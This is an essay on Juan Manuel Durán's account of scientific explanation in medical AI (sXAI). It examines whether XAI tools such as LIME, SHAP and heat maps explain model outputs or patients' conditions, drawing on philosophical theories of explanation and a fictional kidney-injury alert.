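# Juan Manuel Durán's account of scientific explanation in medical AI (sXAI)

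## The 2021 paper and what philosophers mean by a scientific explanation

Explainable AI (XAI) covers methods for making an AI system or its outputs understandable to people. It is in strong demand in medicine, where a model's output can determine which treatment a patient gets. Juan Manuel Durán, a philosopher of science and technology at Delft University of Technology, doubts that much of this work offers explanations as philosophers of science understand them. In *Dissecting scientific explanation in AI (sXAI)* (2021, *Artificial Intelligence*, volume 297, article 103498), he asked what an explanation of a medical system's output must contain to count as scientific.

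Durán calls explainable AI that meets this standard "scientific explainable AI", or sXAI. In the abstract of *Dissecting scientific explanation in AI (sXAI)*, he separates it from other forms of XAI and proposes a structure for it, while staying neutral about which philosophical theory of explanation is right. He adds to that structure the pragmatics of explanation (who receives it, and in what context) and Meaningful Human Explanation, an umbrella term for measures of explanatory power and of the role people play. He also argues that philosophers and computer scientists have long mistaken classifications for explanations. This account of the paper draws on its abstract, Durán's later writing, and passages quoted by other scholars, including Pierce, Van Biesen and colleagues (2022) in *Explainability in medicine in an era of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. Anything that goes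 beyond those texts is labelled as a reconstruction.

### Why medical models are opaque

A neural network consists of layers of artificial neurons. Each connection between neurons has a weight, which determines how much one neuron's output affects the next, and training adjusts the weights automatically to fit the data. Buijsman and Durán (2024) write in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* that a typical machine-learning model has millions of weights and the largest have trillions, too many for anyone to monitor during training or make sense of afterwards. The weights also do not stand for physical quantities. In a conventional model of blood flow, one symbol means pressure and another means volume, but no weight in a network trained on scans has a meaning of this kind.

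Philosophers call the resulting condition epistemic opacity. Buijsman and Durán take their definition from Paul Humphreys, who made it relative to a person and a time: a process is opaque to X at time t if and only if X does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements at t. By this definition, a scanner's processing is opaque to a radiologist who never learned how it turns signals into a picture, though the manufacturer's engineers might be able to explain it to her. In a 2021 paper quoted by Pierce and colleagues, Durán and Karin Jongsma mean something stronger, the "inherent impossibility of humans to survey an algorithm". *Beyond transparency* (Durán 2025) distinguishes two ideas within the term, that the algorithm has too many interacting parts and that humans are too limited to tell which of those parts mattered for a given output. For a medical neural network, the stronger kind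 of opacity is the one to worry about, since the network's builders are in much the same position as the doctor who uses it.

In *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*, Mattioli and Pelillo (2026) still start from the opacity of medical models and report that there is no agreement on what an adequate medical explanation would be.

### What the common tools return

Many XAI tools produce post-hoc explanations, which a separate method computes for a finished model without changing it. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which builds a local surrogate, a simple model that imitates the complicated one near a single case. LIME takes a patient's record, makes many variants by dropping items at random, runs the original model f on each variant, and gives more weight to variants that are closer to the real record. It then looks for the simple model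 g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L measures how badly g imitates f near the patient, π is the closeness weighting, and Ω measures how complicated g is. In the paper's example, a model predicts flu, and LIME returns a short list in which sneezing and headache count for the prediction and the absence of fatigue counts against it.

Such a list can help reveal flaws in the data. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a dataset in which the patient's ID number correlated strongly with the outcome the model had to predict. That flaw is very hard to spot in the raw data, but much easier to spot when the ID number appears in a list of reasons. They also concede that there may be no faithful linear surrogate if the original model is highly non-linear even for inputs close to the patient's.

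*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee 2017) proposed SHAP, a feature attribution method that scores how much each input contributed to a model's output. The scores add up to the difference between the actual prediction and a base value, which is the prediction expected with no information about the patient. Suppose the base value is a 10% risk, and that adding the patient's age alone raises it to 20%, adding smoking alone raises it to 15%, and adding both raises it to 40%. If age is added first, age gets 10 points and smoking gets 20. If smoking is added first, smoking gets 5 and age gets 25. SHAP averages over the two orders, so age scores 17.5 and smoking 12.5. Lundberg and Lee showed that only one additive way of dividing up a prediction meets three conditions: the scores and the base value sum to the output, a missing feature scores zero, and a feature's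 score never falls when the model changes in a way that increases that feature's contribution or leaves it the same.

For images, explanation methods usually produce a heat map, which colours the regions of a scan that counted most towards the classification. Grad-CAM, a common technique, finds these regions by measuring how strongly the score for a class responds to activity in the network's last convolutional layer, which still retains information about position in the image. *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo, 2024) describes a counterfactual explanation as one that gives the smallest change to a case that would have led the system to a different decision. For example, the model would have put the patient in the low-risk group if their blood pressure had been ten points lower.

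### The parts of an explanation

Philosophers of science divide an explanation into an explanandum, which is what needs explaining, and an explanans, which is what explains it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives the example of John Jones, who has a streptococcus infection, takes penicillin and recovers. The explanandum is his recovery. The explanans is that he took penicillin and his strain was not resistant to it. An explanatory relation connects the two, so that the explanans accounts for the explanandum. In this example, most people would say that the relation is causal, because the penicillin caused the recovery.

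When a predictive model is involved, the explanandum becomes ambiguous. According to *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023), confusion in XAI research very often arises because a researcher may want to explain the model's prediction, the condition it predicts, or some element inside the model. For example, asking why the model forecast a recovery for Jones is different from asking why Jones recovered. *Explainable Medical AI* (2025) draws a related distinction between how-explanations, which explain how an algorithm arrived at an output, and why-explanations, which explain why the output is the case, for instance why a mole counts as malignant.

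XAI researchers have adopted the Latin terms but use them differently. In *Unifying VXAI* (2025), the explanandum might be a network's classification of an image, the explanation is a procedure such as Grad-CAM, and the explanans is the heat map it produces. The explanans is therefore whatever the procedure returns when given the explanandum, and researchers evaluate afterwards whether the heat map accounts for the classification. For the philosophers, there is no explanation unless the explanans accounts for the explanandum, and most of their disagreement is about what that relation is.

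### Four theories of the explanatory relation

Modern discussion begins with Carl Hempel, who proposed with Paul Oppenheim in 1948 that to explain something is to derive it from laws of nature. The statement of what is being explained (the explanandum) must follow logically from the statements that explain it (the explanans). The explanans must be true and include at least one law that the derivation needs. For example, Newton's laws explain the position of Mars at a later date because it can be derived from them, together with the masses, positions and velocities of Mars and the sun. Jones's recovery from a streptococcus infection doesn't follow from any law with certainty, and for such cases Hempel added a statistical version in which the explanans has to make the explanandum highly probable. On this account, taking penicillin explains Jones's recovery if the drug cures most streptococcus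 infections, but if it cured fewer than half, it wouldn't explain any patient's recovery.

The standard objection involves a flagpole 10 metres high, with the sun 30 degrees above the horizon. Because light travels in straight lines, the shadow's length is the pole's height divided by the tangent of the angle, about 17.3 metres. This derivation explains why the shadow is that long. But one can also derive the pole's height from the shadow's length and the sun's angle. That derivation also has true premises, valid logic and an indispensable law, yet nobody thinks the pole is 10 metres high because of its shadow, so a correct derivation can fail to explain. Similarly, a doctor may rightly infer flu from sneezing and headache, but these symptoms do not explain the flu, because the flu causes them.

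The obvious fix is to bring in causes. Wesley Salmon first tried to do this with statistics alone. On his account, a factor is relevant to an outcome if the outcome's probability given the factor differs from its probability in the whole group. For example, penicillin changes a streptococcus patient's chance of a quick recovery unless the strain is resistant. But the same statistical pattern can fit several causal structures. A common cause with two effects can produce the same dependences as a chain in which one thing causes a second, which causes a third.

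By 1984 Salmon had come to think that explaining an event means tracing the physical causal processes and interactions that led up to it. A causal process is one that can carry a mark along, as a moving ball carries a scratch. A shadow cannot carry a mark, so the theory correctly excludes it. The theory has more difficulty with relevance. In Salmon's own example, a man takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. As Christopher Hitchcock pointed out, the pills dissolve, enter the bloodstream and go through real causal processes, but they have nothing to do with the outcome.

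After Salmon, mechanists such as Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver, whose 2000 paper Durán cites, took their examples from biology. They hold that we explain an outcome by describing the organised parts whose interactions produce it. A randomised trial can establish that a drug works, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) notes, the trial alone does not reveal the drug's mechanism of action. Philosophers disagree about how much detail a mechanistic explanation needs. Craver considers even the original Hodgkin–Huxley model of the nerve impulse only a sketch, because it did not specify the molecular workings that open and close the channels in the cell membrane. Critics reply that omitting detail sometimes improves an explanation.

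Philip Kitcher's unificationism treats causes as secondary. On this view, to explain is to derive many phenomena from few patterns of argument, and the stricter the patterns the better. For example, "Organisms with two copies of the sickling allele develop sickle-cell anaemia" fits the schema "Organisms homozygous for A develop P", which geneticists can reuse for other alleles and traits. Kitcher, like Hempel, takes the explanatory relation to be derivation, but he counts only derivations from the most economical set of patterns. *Scientific Explanation and Natural Language* (2022) therefore groups Kitcher with Hempel under "epistemic" accounts and puts Salmon under "ontic" ones, which place the explanatory relation in the world rather than in an argument.

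Kitcher has an ingenious answer to the flagpole problem. People already explain an object's dimensions by how it came about and what has happened to it since. A rule for deriving heights from shadows would add a pattern but no new conclusions, so Kitcher's account excludes it. This answer works less well in some other cases. Newtonian mechanics works in both directions of time, so deriving the planets' present motions from their future ones looks just as economical as the reverse, but most people would not consider it an explanation.

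Durán himself leans toward unificationism. Buijsman and Durán list the 2021 paper among his works that approach explanation and machine learning from a unificationist perspective, which fits a little awkwardly with the abstract's neutrality between theories of explanation. One way to reconcile the two is that the proposed structure can take any theory of explanation and Durán would choose unificationism, though this is a reconstruction.

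James Woodward's manipulationist account starts from experiments. C causes E if some intervention on C would change E or its probability, where an intervention is an ideal manipulation of C that can affect E only through C. An explanation needs a true causal generalisation and the actual conditions, from which the outcome follows. Together these must also show how the outcome would have differed if the conditions had been different. Jones's penicillin helps explain his quick recovery because without it his chance of recovering quickly would have been lower. The flagpole's height helps explain the length of its shadow because a taller pole would cast a longer one. The shadow's length doesn't explain the pole's height, since the shadow also grows towards evening while the pole stays the same. The man's birth control pills don't explain why he isn't pregnant either, because he still wouldn't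 be pregnant without them.

Woodward's account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, does not try to cover non-causal explanations, and the causal generalisations it uses often hold only within a range. Hooke's law, for example, fails when a spring is stretched too far. The account's resemblance to the counterfactual explanations of XAI can also mislead. Editing the blood pressure in a patient's file is an intervention on the model's input. If the model's risk estimate falls as a result, then by Woodward's standard the edit helps explain why the model gave its original estimate. It does not show whether lowering the patient's actual blood pressure would lower the actual risk, which is a separate causal question that requires evidence about patients.

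## Why classifying a patient is not explaining the result

Durán's main charge against XAI is that much of it sorts and predicts without explaining. He makes the argument on page 3 of the 2021 paper, in passages that Pierce and colleagues quote. It has three premises:

1. A scientific explanation "grows our understanding of *why* a given output is the case".
2. Predictions, classifications and descriptions do other work, such as "organizing our knowledge and possibly forecasting new cases".
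3. Much of what people now call XAI yields only classifications and predictions.

If all three premises hold, much of XAI does not explain outputs scientifically. The third premise is about much of XAI, not all of it, so one tool that does explain outputs would not refute it.

That premise looks odd at first, because a heat map or a list of scores is not obviously a classification. One possible reconstruction is based on what the tools compute. LIME's surrogate is itself a predictive model, and SHAP splits a prediction into parts. Both give the doctor more detail about the prediction but no new information about the disease.

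### An invented kidney alert

Acute kidney injury (AKI) is damage to the kidneys that makes them lose function rapidly. Suppose a hospital runs a model that estimates each intensive-care patient's risk of AKI and alerts the doctor when the estimate passes 0.50. For one patient, a feature attribution method returns the following (the case and its numbers are fictional):

| Item | Contribution to the estimate |
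| --- | --- |
| Baseline risk | 0.10 |
| High creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear | +0.22 |
| Low urine output | +0.12 |
| Mechanical ventilation | +0.08 |
| Model's estimate | 0.52 |

The doctor learns that creatinine counted most and that the patient only just passed the threshold. If she knows the laboratory mixed up two blood samples that morning, she has a good reason to discount the alert. What she learns is useful, but all of it concerns the model's calculation.

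The doctor does not learn why this patient's kidneys are failing, if they are. Sepsis, dehydration and a toxic drug can each raise creatinine, and they call for different treatments. Creatinine builds up because the kidneys are already filtering less, so it is a sign of the injury rather than its cause. Pierce and colleagues mention that urine output is one of the criteria in the widely accepted KDIGO definition of AKI, which means that low urine output is part of what doctors mean by the term. They also cite a review that found 44 different definitions of AKI across prediction models, so the doctor may not know exactly what the 0.52 is a risk of. Ventilation's score of 0.08 is also compatible with two explanations, since ventilation might be harming the kidneys or the sickest patients might simply be the ones on ventilators.

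The scores don't even show what the model would have done with a different patient. Without the ventilator, the model might still have raised an alert, even though subtracting the ventilator's score of 0.08 from 0.52 gives 0.44, which is below the threshold. SHAP scores are averages, so they can differ from the effect of removing one feature. In the earlier example with age and smoking, smoking scored 12.5 points, but withholding it from the model lowers the estimate by 20 points.

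Somebody at the hospital chose the threshold of 0.50, presumably by weighing missed cases against false alarms. Neither the patient nor the model's weights can explain why it has that value.

According to Pierce and colleagues, a scientific explanation of an AKI model would have to clarify whether and why a factor helps cause AKI, and how much of the AKI and the associated mortality is attributable to it. "Attributable" in medicine usually refers to the share of a disease that would disappear without the factor, which is easy to confuse with a feature attribution, a share of the model's output. Ventilation could have an attribution of 0.08 for this patient without causing kidney injury in anyone.

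### How-explanations and why-explanations

In his later chapter *Explainable Medical AI* (2025), Durán distinguishes how-explanations from why-explanations. A how-explanation of the alert would trace the route from the patient's record to 0.52, as the table above roughly does. A why-explanation would explain why the patient is at high risk. Durán writes that how-explanations have received most of the attention, both in the technical literature and from philosophers. He finds the neglect of why-explanations unfortunate because they have epistemic and moral value, though he sees interest in them growing.

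His examples are an algorithm that suggests a treatment, recommends a drug dosage or determines that a mole is malignant. Why-questions about these results are ambiguous in the same way as the question about Jones's recovery. "Why does the algorithm determine that the mole is malignant?" might be about the model, which calls for a how-explanation despite the word "why", or about the mole and the mutations that made its cells multiply. It might also be a request for grounds, such as the mole's ragged border and the evidence connecting ragged borders with melanoma. A dermatologist asked this by a colleague would probably give such grounds.

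The 2021 phrase, "why a given output is the case", seems to fit the question about the mole best, since the output "malignant" is the case only if the mole really is malignant. This reading is a reconstruction, and it works less well for dosages, because a recommended dose is not a fact about the patient that has causes. Asking why a dose "is the case" must mean something like asking why it is right for the patient, which involves the aims of the treatment as well as the biology.

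Buijsman and Durán discuss a clearer pair of terms from Sanja Srećković and colleagues. A process explanation accounts for how a model reached a prediction, and a phenomenon explanation accounts for the thing it predicts. Srećković and colleagues think that machine learning makes process explanations harder to get because the models are too complex to survey, and phenomenon explanations harder to get because the models find correlations without a theory to identify which are causal. The first problem also worsens the second, because nobody can design experiments to test whether a model's correlations are causal without first extracting them. On this view, a good how-explanation is often the first step towards a why-explanation, and Durán's contrast between the two should not obscure that.

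Emily Sullivan, who also discusses a model that classifies moles, is more hopeful. Doctors already have strong evidence connecting a mole's appearance with its type. Sullivan argues that this evidence links the model closely enough to real moles for the model to provide understanding, and that newly discovered visual patterns can add to that understanding once researchers investigate them. Buijsman and Durán point out that she does not discuss how anyone would identify those patterns, or what to do if they are too complicated to grasp. They conclude that whether and how explanations arise from machine-learning models remains an open question.

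### Can a classification bring understanding, or even explain?

Durán contrasts explaining with organising knowledge. According to Buijsman and Durán, Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart think that classification can improve understanding even when it only organises knowledge. They draw on Victor Gijsbers, who argued in 2013 that some classifications, such as those in biology, improve our understanding of species without explaining anything. Räz and Beisbart call this objectual understanding, which is understanding of a whole domain and involves grasping how the things in it are connected, even if the connections are only logical or probabilistic. A model that sorted AKI patients into groups with very different outcomes could give doctors this sort of understanding before anyone knew why the groups differed.

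This doesn't contradict Durán, because he ties explanation to understanding *why*, and Räz and Beisbart agree that objectual understanding can come without understanding why. But it does count against dismissing something as "only a classification".

A more serious difficulty is that on some theories of explanation, a classification can explain. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, illustrate Hempel's statistical account with a breast cancer patient who carries a mutated BRCA1 gene. The mutation raises the probability of breast cancer and she carries it, and on Hempel's account these two facts together explain her cancer. That explanation consists mostly of putting her in the class of carriers.

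Durán could reply that the example persuades us only because the mutation helps to cause the cancer. High creatinine also raises the probability of AKI but doesn't explain it. Mattioli and Pelillo credit the philosopher Kenneth Schaffner with a distinction that supports this reply: statistical correlations describe regularities, while probabilistic causal claims describe tendencies that can guide understanding and clinical decisions. The reply seems right, but it rejects Hempel's statistical account, and Durán promises neutrality between theories of explanation in the abstract of his 2021 paper. He can be neutral only between theories that already rule out mere classification as explanation.

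Erasmus and colleagues go further and deny that XAI lacks explanations. They argue that Hempel's two accounts, Salmon's causal account and the mechanists' account all apply to neural networks, just as they would to any other phenomenon. They think an explanation can be complex and still be an explanation. Suppose a law L, together with some observations, entails a result. If we replace L with a long list of laws that jointly entail L, the argument becomes harder to follow, but the deduction is still valid and so still explains the result. On this view, doctors lack an explanation they can understand. Erasmus and colleagues use "interpretation" only for the step from one explanation to a more understandable one.

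This contradicts Durán's first premise, which connects explanation with understanding. Páez objects in *Axe the X in XAI*, a chapter for a volume that Durán co-edits, that it is a mistake to apply the four accounts to deep neural networks as one would to a natural phenomenon. Even if Erasmus and colleagues are right, the explanandum in their argument is still the network's output. A complete derivation of 0.52 from the patient's record and the model's weights would explain the calculation, but the doctor would know no more about the kidneys than before.

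### Whether XAI was trying to explain scientifically

Perhaps XAI researchers never meant to offer scientific explanations. In *Causability and explainability of artificial intelligence in medicine*, Holzinger, Langs and colleagues (2019) list three types of explanation: those physicians give one another in medical reporting, those teachers give students, and scientific explanations in the strict sense. They say they mean the first. A radiologist who tells a surgeon where the shadow is and what makes it suspicious has explained the finding by hospital standards, without any theory of how tumours form. If a heat map is meant to do the same, Durán is criticising it for failing to do something its makers did not intend.

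Holzinger and colleagues weaken this defence by going on to ask for much more. They use "explainability" for highlighting the parts of a model or its input that contributed to a prediction, which is close to what Durán calls a how-explanation. They argue that medicine also needs "causability", their term for how well an explanation helps an expert to understand causes in the setting where it is used, judged by whether it works, how much effort it takes and how satisfied the expert is. Measuring this requires a causal model. Most machine-learning algorithms do not have one, so somebody would have to define a mapping between the algorithm and a causal model that people can follow. Two years before Durán's paper, Holzinger and colleagues had disclaimed scientific explanation but still found the usual medical XAI tools inadequate, for a reason similar to his.

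*Explainable AI in healthcare* describes the same mismatch from the users' side. XAI methods provide information about how models make predictions, but for many of the people involved, from patients to developers of medical guidelines, the relevant explanations are causal. If that is correct, the objection defends the tool builders more than their tools, because a method can do exactly what its designers intended and still mislead a doctor who takes "explanation" to mean an account of the illness.

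### The manipulationist alternative

The most developed philosophical defence of XAI uses Woodward's manipulationist account, on which an explanation shows how the outcome would change under interventions. In *The Explanation Game*, Watson and Floridi imagine a player, Alice, who wants to know why a model gave a certain output. Her helper, Bob, can query the model as often as he likes. He fits a simpler model around her case, and she asks him what the output would have been with different inputs until she can answer such questions herself.

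Watson and Floridi add two requirements to Woodward's. Suppose Bob explains an image classifier's output to Alice by writing out the model's entire formula, which has a hundred layers of a million parameters each. The formula is accurate and gives the right answer for every altered image, so it meets Woodward's conditions, but Alice can't use it. An explanation must therefore be simple enough for her to use. It must also be relevant to her decision. They describe a bank that lends only to people who are white or wealthy and turns down a poor black applicant. If the bank tells her it refused because of her finances, the explanation is accurate and simple, but it conceals what she most needs to know, which is that the bank would have lent to her if she were white.

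Buijsman, Durán's co-author, has also built an account of XAI on Woodward's theory. On this account, a rule G explains why a model b gave its output for an input X₁ if G reproduces that output to within a chosen margin, so that G(X₁) = b(X₁) ± δ, and is also correct, to within the same margin, for at least one other input X₂ for which the model's output is different. For the fictional kidney model, G might be the rule that a ventilated patient with low urine output gets an estimate of 0.30, plus 0.11 for each multiple of normal creatinine above one. A patient at three times the normal level gets 0.52, and the same patient at twice the normal level would get 0.41 and cause no alert. If the model behaves this way, the rule explains its output in a way that the list of scores did not, because it shows how the estimate depends on creatinine.

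This answers the claim that XAI can only classify and predict. But it concerns the model alone, and dependence inside a model can reverse the causal order outside it. If an algorithm calculates a flagpole's height from its shadow, the shadow's length explains the algorithm's answer but not the pole's height. Likewise, dialysis clears creatinine from the blood, so it would lower the kidney model's estimate without repairing the kidneys.

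Durán gives a similar reply in *Causal-Manipulationist Approaches to Explaining Machine Learning*, his chapter in *The Routledge Handbook of Causality and Causal Methods* (2025). He says both approaches have made significant progress, but that they aim to explain how an algorithm generates a given output and do not adequately answer why-questions.

This description of Watson and Floridi is hard to dispute. They say themselves that their explanations target the algorithm, not the phenomenon it predicts. They note in favor of this target that querying a model is fast and cheap, while experiments in the natural and social sciences can be slow, expensive or dangerous. Their approach could still lead indirectly to why-explanations. If a model sorts patients with a poorly understood disease into subtypes with very different prognoses, it has probably detected a real difference between patients,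 and XAI methods can identify the features it relies on and suggest hypotheses about mechanisms. Researchers would still have to test those hypotheses on something other than the model.

How-explanations of a model may not even be causal. *Machine Learning models as Mathematics* argues that it is better not to think of machine-learning systems in strict causal terms, because they are abstract and mathematical, although interventions on them still make sense. Without causation, something else has to determine which way the explanation runs, which is a version of the flagpole problem. Durán takes up a related issue in his chapter, where he asks which relations of dependence could support an answer to a why-question, and what might replace the usual requirement that an explanation be true.

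## What a scientific explanation of an AI output must contain

On Durán's account, a scientific explanation of an output must state the explanandum, the explanans and the relation between them. The abstract of *Dissecting scientific explanation in AI (sXAI)* presents these three as the structure of sXAI but does not specify what each can be. James Overton's account of scientific explanation, which *A general framework for scientifically inspired explanations in AI* (2020) adopts, is more specific. In his account, an explanation links two items, each from one of five categories: data, entities, kinds, models and theories. In the kidney case, a creatinine reading is a piece of data, the patient is an entity, septic patients are a kind, an equation for how fast kidneys clear creatinine is a model, and the theories come from physiology.

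Durán seems to require more of an explanation than that its three parts be present. Mattioli (2026), in *The Epistemology of Explainable AI*, cites him as requiring a formal link between an XAI model and the original model, such as isomorphism (an exact match of structure) or similarity. LIME's surrogate only has to give roughly the same outputs as the original for cases similar to one patient's, so it would probably fail a strict version of this requirement. Mattioli adds that many surrogate methods don't formally guarantee such a link.

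The table below is a reconstruction that shows two ways to fill in the structure for the fictional kidney alert. The patient is assumed to have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

| | Explaining the model's output | Explaining the patient's condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explanandum | The model returned 0.52 | The patient's kidneys are losing function |
| Explanans | The patient's record and the model's weights | The patient has sepsis, and sepsis can injure the kidneys |
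| Explanatory relation | The record and weights entail 0.52 | The sepsis caused the injury |
| What would count against it | Redoing the calculation gives another number | The injury began before the infection |

Even "the kidneys are losing function" is too loose to serve as an explanandum. Pierce and colleagues point out that two programmers can both adopt the KDIGO definition and still classify patients differently. One may use the patient's measured weight and the other an ideal weight, or one may require low urine output in every hour of a twelve-hour period and the other only a low total. If the doctor wants to explain a death, the explanation needs a different explanans, because sepsis can kill in ways that don't involve the kidneys. Pierce and colleagues imagine a drug that completely prevents acute kidney injury (AKI) in septic patients. Predicting how many lives it would save would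 require knowing how many of the deaths are due to kidney injury.

### The output or the disease

It is unclear whether Durán wants to explain the patient's condition or the model's output. His phrase "why a given output is the case" suggests the condition, while his demand for a formal link between two models suggests the output. Others in the field have chosen between these two meanings. Boge and Mosig, in *Put it to the Test*, quote the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who uses "explanation" for an understanding of how a model works, as opposed to how the world works.

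Sullivan's work suggests how a model might be connected to the world. As Buijsman and Durán describe it, she starts from Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which a person moves house if more than 70% of the neighbours belong to the other group. Two groups that follow this rule end up living apart, whatever the starting arrangement and whether the model is run on a draughtboard or a computer. The model explains real segregation only if real people tend to move for this reason. Sullivan calls a lack of evidence connecting a model to its target "link uncertainty", and she thinks it hinders understanding more than opacity does. She considers link uncertainty low for the skin-lesion classifier because dermatologists already have evidence about moles.

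Räz and Beisbart object that we know the rule in Schelling's model because Schelling put it there, whereas nobody put one into the skin-lesion classifier. The dermatologists' evidence makes it likely that some visual rule works, but doesn't show which one the network uses. They also think that a strong notion of understanding requires explanation, and that Sullivan sometimes explains the wrong thing. She writes that we can use another medical model to answer how it is possible to predict a range of diseases. They reply that this question is about predictive modelling, not the diseases.

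Their objection seems right, and the problem would remain even if the network's rule were known. Suppose the classifier relies on ragged borders, whose link to melanoma is well established. That rule accounts for the classifier's output, but a ragged border did not make the mole malignant. Buijsman and Durán see a similar problem in a climate example from Benedikt Knüsel and Christoph Baumberger. A machine-learning model, like a simple physical model, reproduces the past century's warming only when its inputs include human activity. This is a reason to think that human activity matters, but it doesn't explain why human activity warms the planet. Buijsman and Durán also doubt that anyone could reduce the link uncertainty enough without the physical model. Likewise, if physiologists have to supply the mechanism before a medical classifier can explain anything, the classifier adds no new explanation.

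### Can a neutral structure decide a case?

If an engineer printed out the patient's record, every weight in the kidney model and every step of the calculation that leads to 0.52, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher would say that the printout explains the output. In their example, which Páez quotes, a network classifies an image. The weights and connections take the place of Hempel's laws, the pixel values are the particular facts, and the classification follows from them.

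A 2022 reply in the journal *Philosophy & Technology* holds that neural networks are not explainable on unificationism. This conclusion is understandable, because Kitcher values economy, and millions of weights that serve a single model are very uneconomical premises. Erasmus and Brunet also discussed unificationism in another 2022 paper, but Páez thinks their argument there depends on their case for Hempel's deductive account.

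The printout fills all three slots in the same way whichever theory one holds. The disagreement is over whether that kind of derivation counts as an explanation, and a structure that is neutral between the theories cannot settle it.

A neutral structure can still expose a gap. Researchers who present a heat map often don't state how the highlighted region is supposed to relate to the classification. The region may have changed the output, or it may only tend to accompany such outputs. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* asks researchers to be clear about this relation, and adds that we usually want causal relations, which are harder to establish than associations. Requiring researchers to specify the relation would improve much XAI research without committing them to a theory.

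The slots also constrain one another, which makes full neutrality difficult. Páez observes that the four theories Erasmus and colleagues use all explain individual facts or events, so anyone who wants to explain an entire model, as many XAI researchers do, needs a different theory. When Erasmus and colleagues apply Hempel's statistical account, they explain why the network's outputs are accurate in general, whereas Hempel wanted to explain single events. When they apply Salmon's account, they describe signals passing between nodes, by analogy with neurons. Páez replies that numbers passing through a function are not a physical process and carry no marks. Physical processes do occur in the hardware, but he cites Durán's earlier argument that these do not determine the computational result, since each run of an algorithm uses different physical elements.

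If Durán, who leans towards unificationism, rejects the printout on unificationist grounds, he has a principled reason but is no longer neutral. He could instead reject it because it explains the number but not the kidneys, a reason that needs no theory of explanation. That seems the better reply, but it means that the choice of explanandum decides the case and the rest of the structure contributes little.

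### Must the explanation be true?

Philosophers writing on XAI call Hempel's requirement that an explanation be true "factivity". Páez argues that explanations of neural networks cannot meet it. Erasmus and colleagues hold that every output has an explanation. Páez objects that this is trivial if an explanation is whatever produced the output, known or unknown, and false if an explanation is a true description that somebody could write down, since such a description is not always available.

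One of Páez's arguments concerns identifiability. Many different settings of a network's weights can fit the training data equally well, so he concludes that nobody can verify which setting produced a given output. This argument is weak because the hospital's computer runs a particular file, and anyone with access to that file can read the weights, even if the training data don't single them out. A vendor may refuse access, but that is a commercial obstacle. Páez's argument that a list of weights does not amount to a law is stronger. Hempel denied that a conjunction of statements about particular cases, however long, could be a law, and a trained network's weights describe a single artefact.

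Durán's case against surrogates rests on Rudin's remark that "explanations must be wrong." If a surrogate matched the original model perfectly, it would equal the original, and nobody would need both. Every surrogate is therefore false somewhere, but a statement based on one can still be true. For example, "For patients like this one, the estimate rises by about 0.11 with each multiple of normal creatinine" can be true of a model that behaves differently for other patients. Factivity rules out presenting the surrogate as the model, but it permits approximations that researchers label as such and check.

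Factivity also requires the explanandum to be true, which limits why-explanations. If a model calls a benign mole malignant, no true account can explain why the mole is malignant. The doctor can still get a how-explanation, because the model did return that output. Why-explanations are therefore available only for correct outputs, yet doctors often want explanations in order to find out whether an output is correct. A failed search for a cause might lead them to suspect an error. Risk estimates avoid part of the problem, since an estimate of high risk can be true even if the patient stays well.

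Páez would drop factivity and aim for understanding, which he measures by what people can do with a model. Surrogates would then need only be "true enough", a phrase he takes from the philosopher Catherine Elgin. The abstract of *Causal-Manipulationist Approaches to Explaining Machine Learning* also mentions an alternative to factivity but does not specify it. Mattioli reviews several weaker conditions that could replace factivity. Nicholas Rescher accepted premises when there was enough evidence that they were probably true. Ernest Nagel asked for reasonable evidence and no compelling reason to think the premises false. Jonathan Kvanvig, writing about understanding, required the central beliefs to be true but tolerated errors in peripheral ones.

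Doctors are rarely certain that sepsis caused a kidney injury, but they often have good evidence, so the explanation in the right-hand column of the table would meet Rescher's condition or Nagel's. An explanation that presents a surrogate as the model itself would meet neither, because everyone knows that claim is false. It would be acceptable only on something like Elgin's view, which requires a judgement about how much falsehood is tolerable when a patient's treatment depends on the explanation.

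### Who is asking, and why

The second component of Durán's account is the pragmatics of explanation. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) quotes Bas van Fraassen's view that explanation is "a three-term relation between theory, fact, and context". For van Fraassen, a why-question asks why one thing happened rather than some alternative, and context supplies the alternative. Suppose someone asks why this patient's kidneys are failing when those of the patient in the next bed, who also has sepsis, are not. Sepsis doesn't answer the question because both patients have it, but a toxic drug that only the first patient received might. If the question is why the kidneys are failing today rather than yesterday, the answer may depend on when the infection spread.

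Mattioli and Pelillo describe how different audiences need different things from an explanation. Physicians need enough causal and probabilistic detail to justify an intervention. In an emergency they look for immediate causes they can change, whereas in preventive medicine they care more about lifestyle and inherited risk. Patients need an explanation in everyday language that connects their symptoms with causes they can understand. Regulators need evidence that supports accountability, reproducibility and auditing.

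For the kidney alert, the doctor would want to know whether sepsis, dehydration or a drug is responsible, and how likely each treatment is to help. The patient might want to hear that an infection is straining the kidneys and what the staff will do about it. A regulator would ask which definition of AKI the developers used, whether the same record always produces the same estimate, and who chose the threshold of 0.50. The doctor and the patient are mostly asking about the patient's condition, and the regulator about the model. On this reading, which is a reconstruction, pragmatics resolves the ambiguity of the explanandum, because the two columns answer different people's questions.

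In his abstract, Durán does not specify whether context determines only the question, with the facts still determining the answer, or can also lower the standard of truth for some audiences. The first reading is safer. An explanation given to a patient can leave out most of what the doctor's contains, but both should be true of the same kidneys. Mattioli and Pelillo warn that explanations can be plausible without being faithful to the model, and that heat maps can raise users' confidence even when they misrepresent how the model produced its output.

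### Meaningful Human Explanation and current measurement

Durán's third component, Meaningful Human Explanation, calls for measures of explanatory power and of people's involvement, but the abstract does not name any.

Explanatory power is hard to measure neutrally. A unificationist would count the conclusions an explanation's pattern yields, while someone who follows Woodward would count the questions it answers about what would happen if things were different. The account of sepsis might do well by both measures, but an explanation of a rare drug reaction could answer many such questions about one patient and unify almost nothing.

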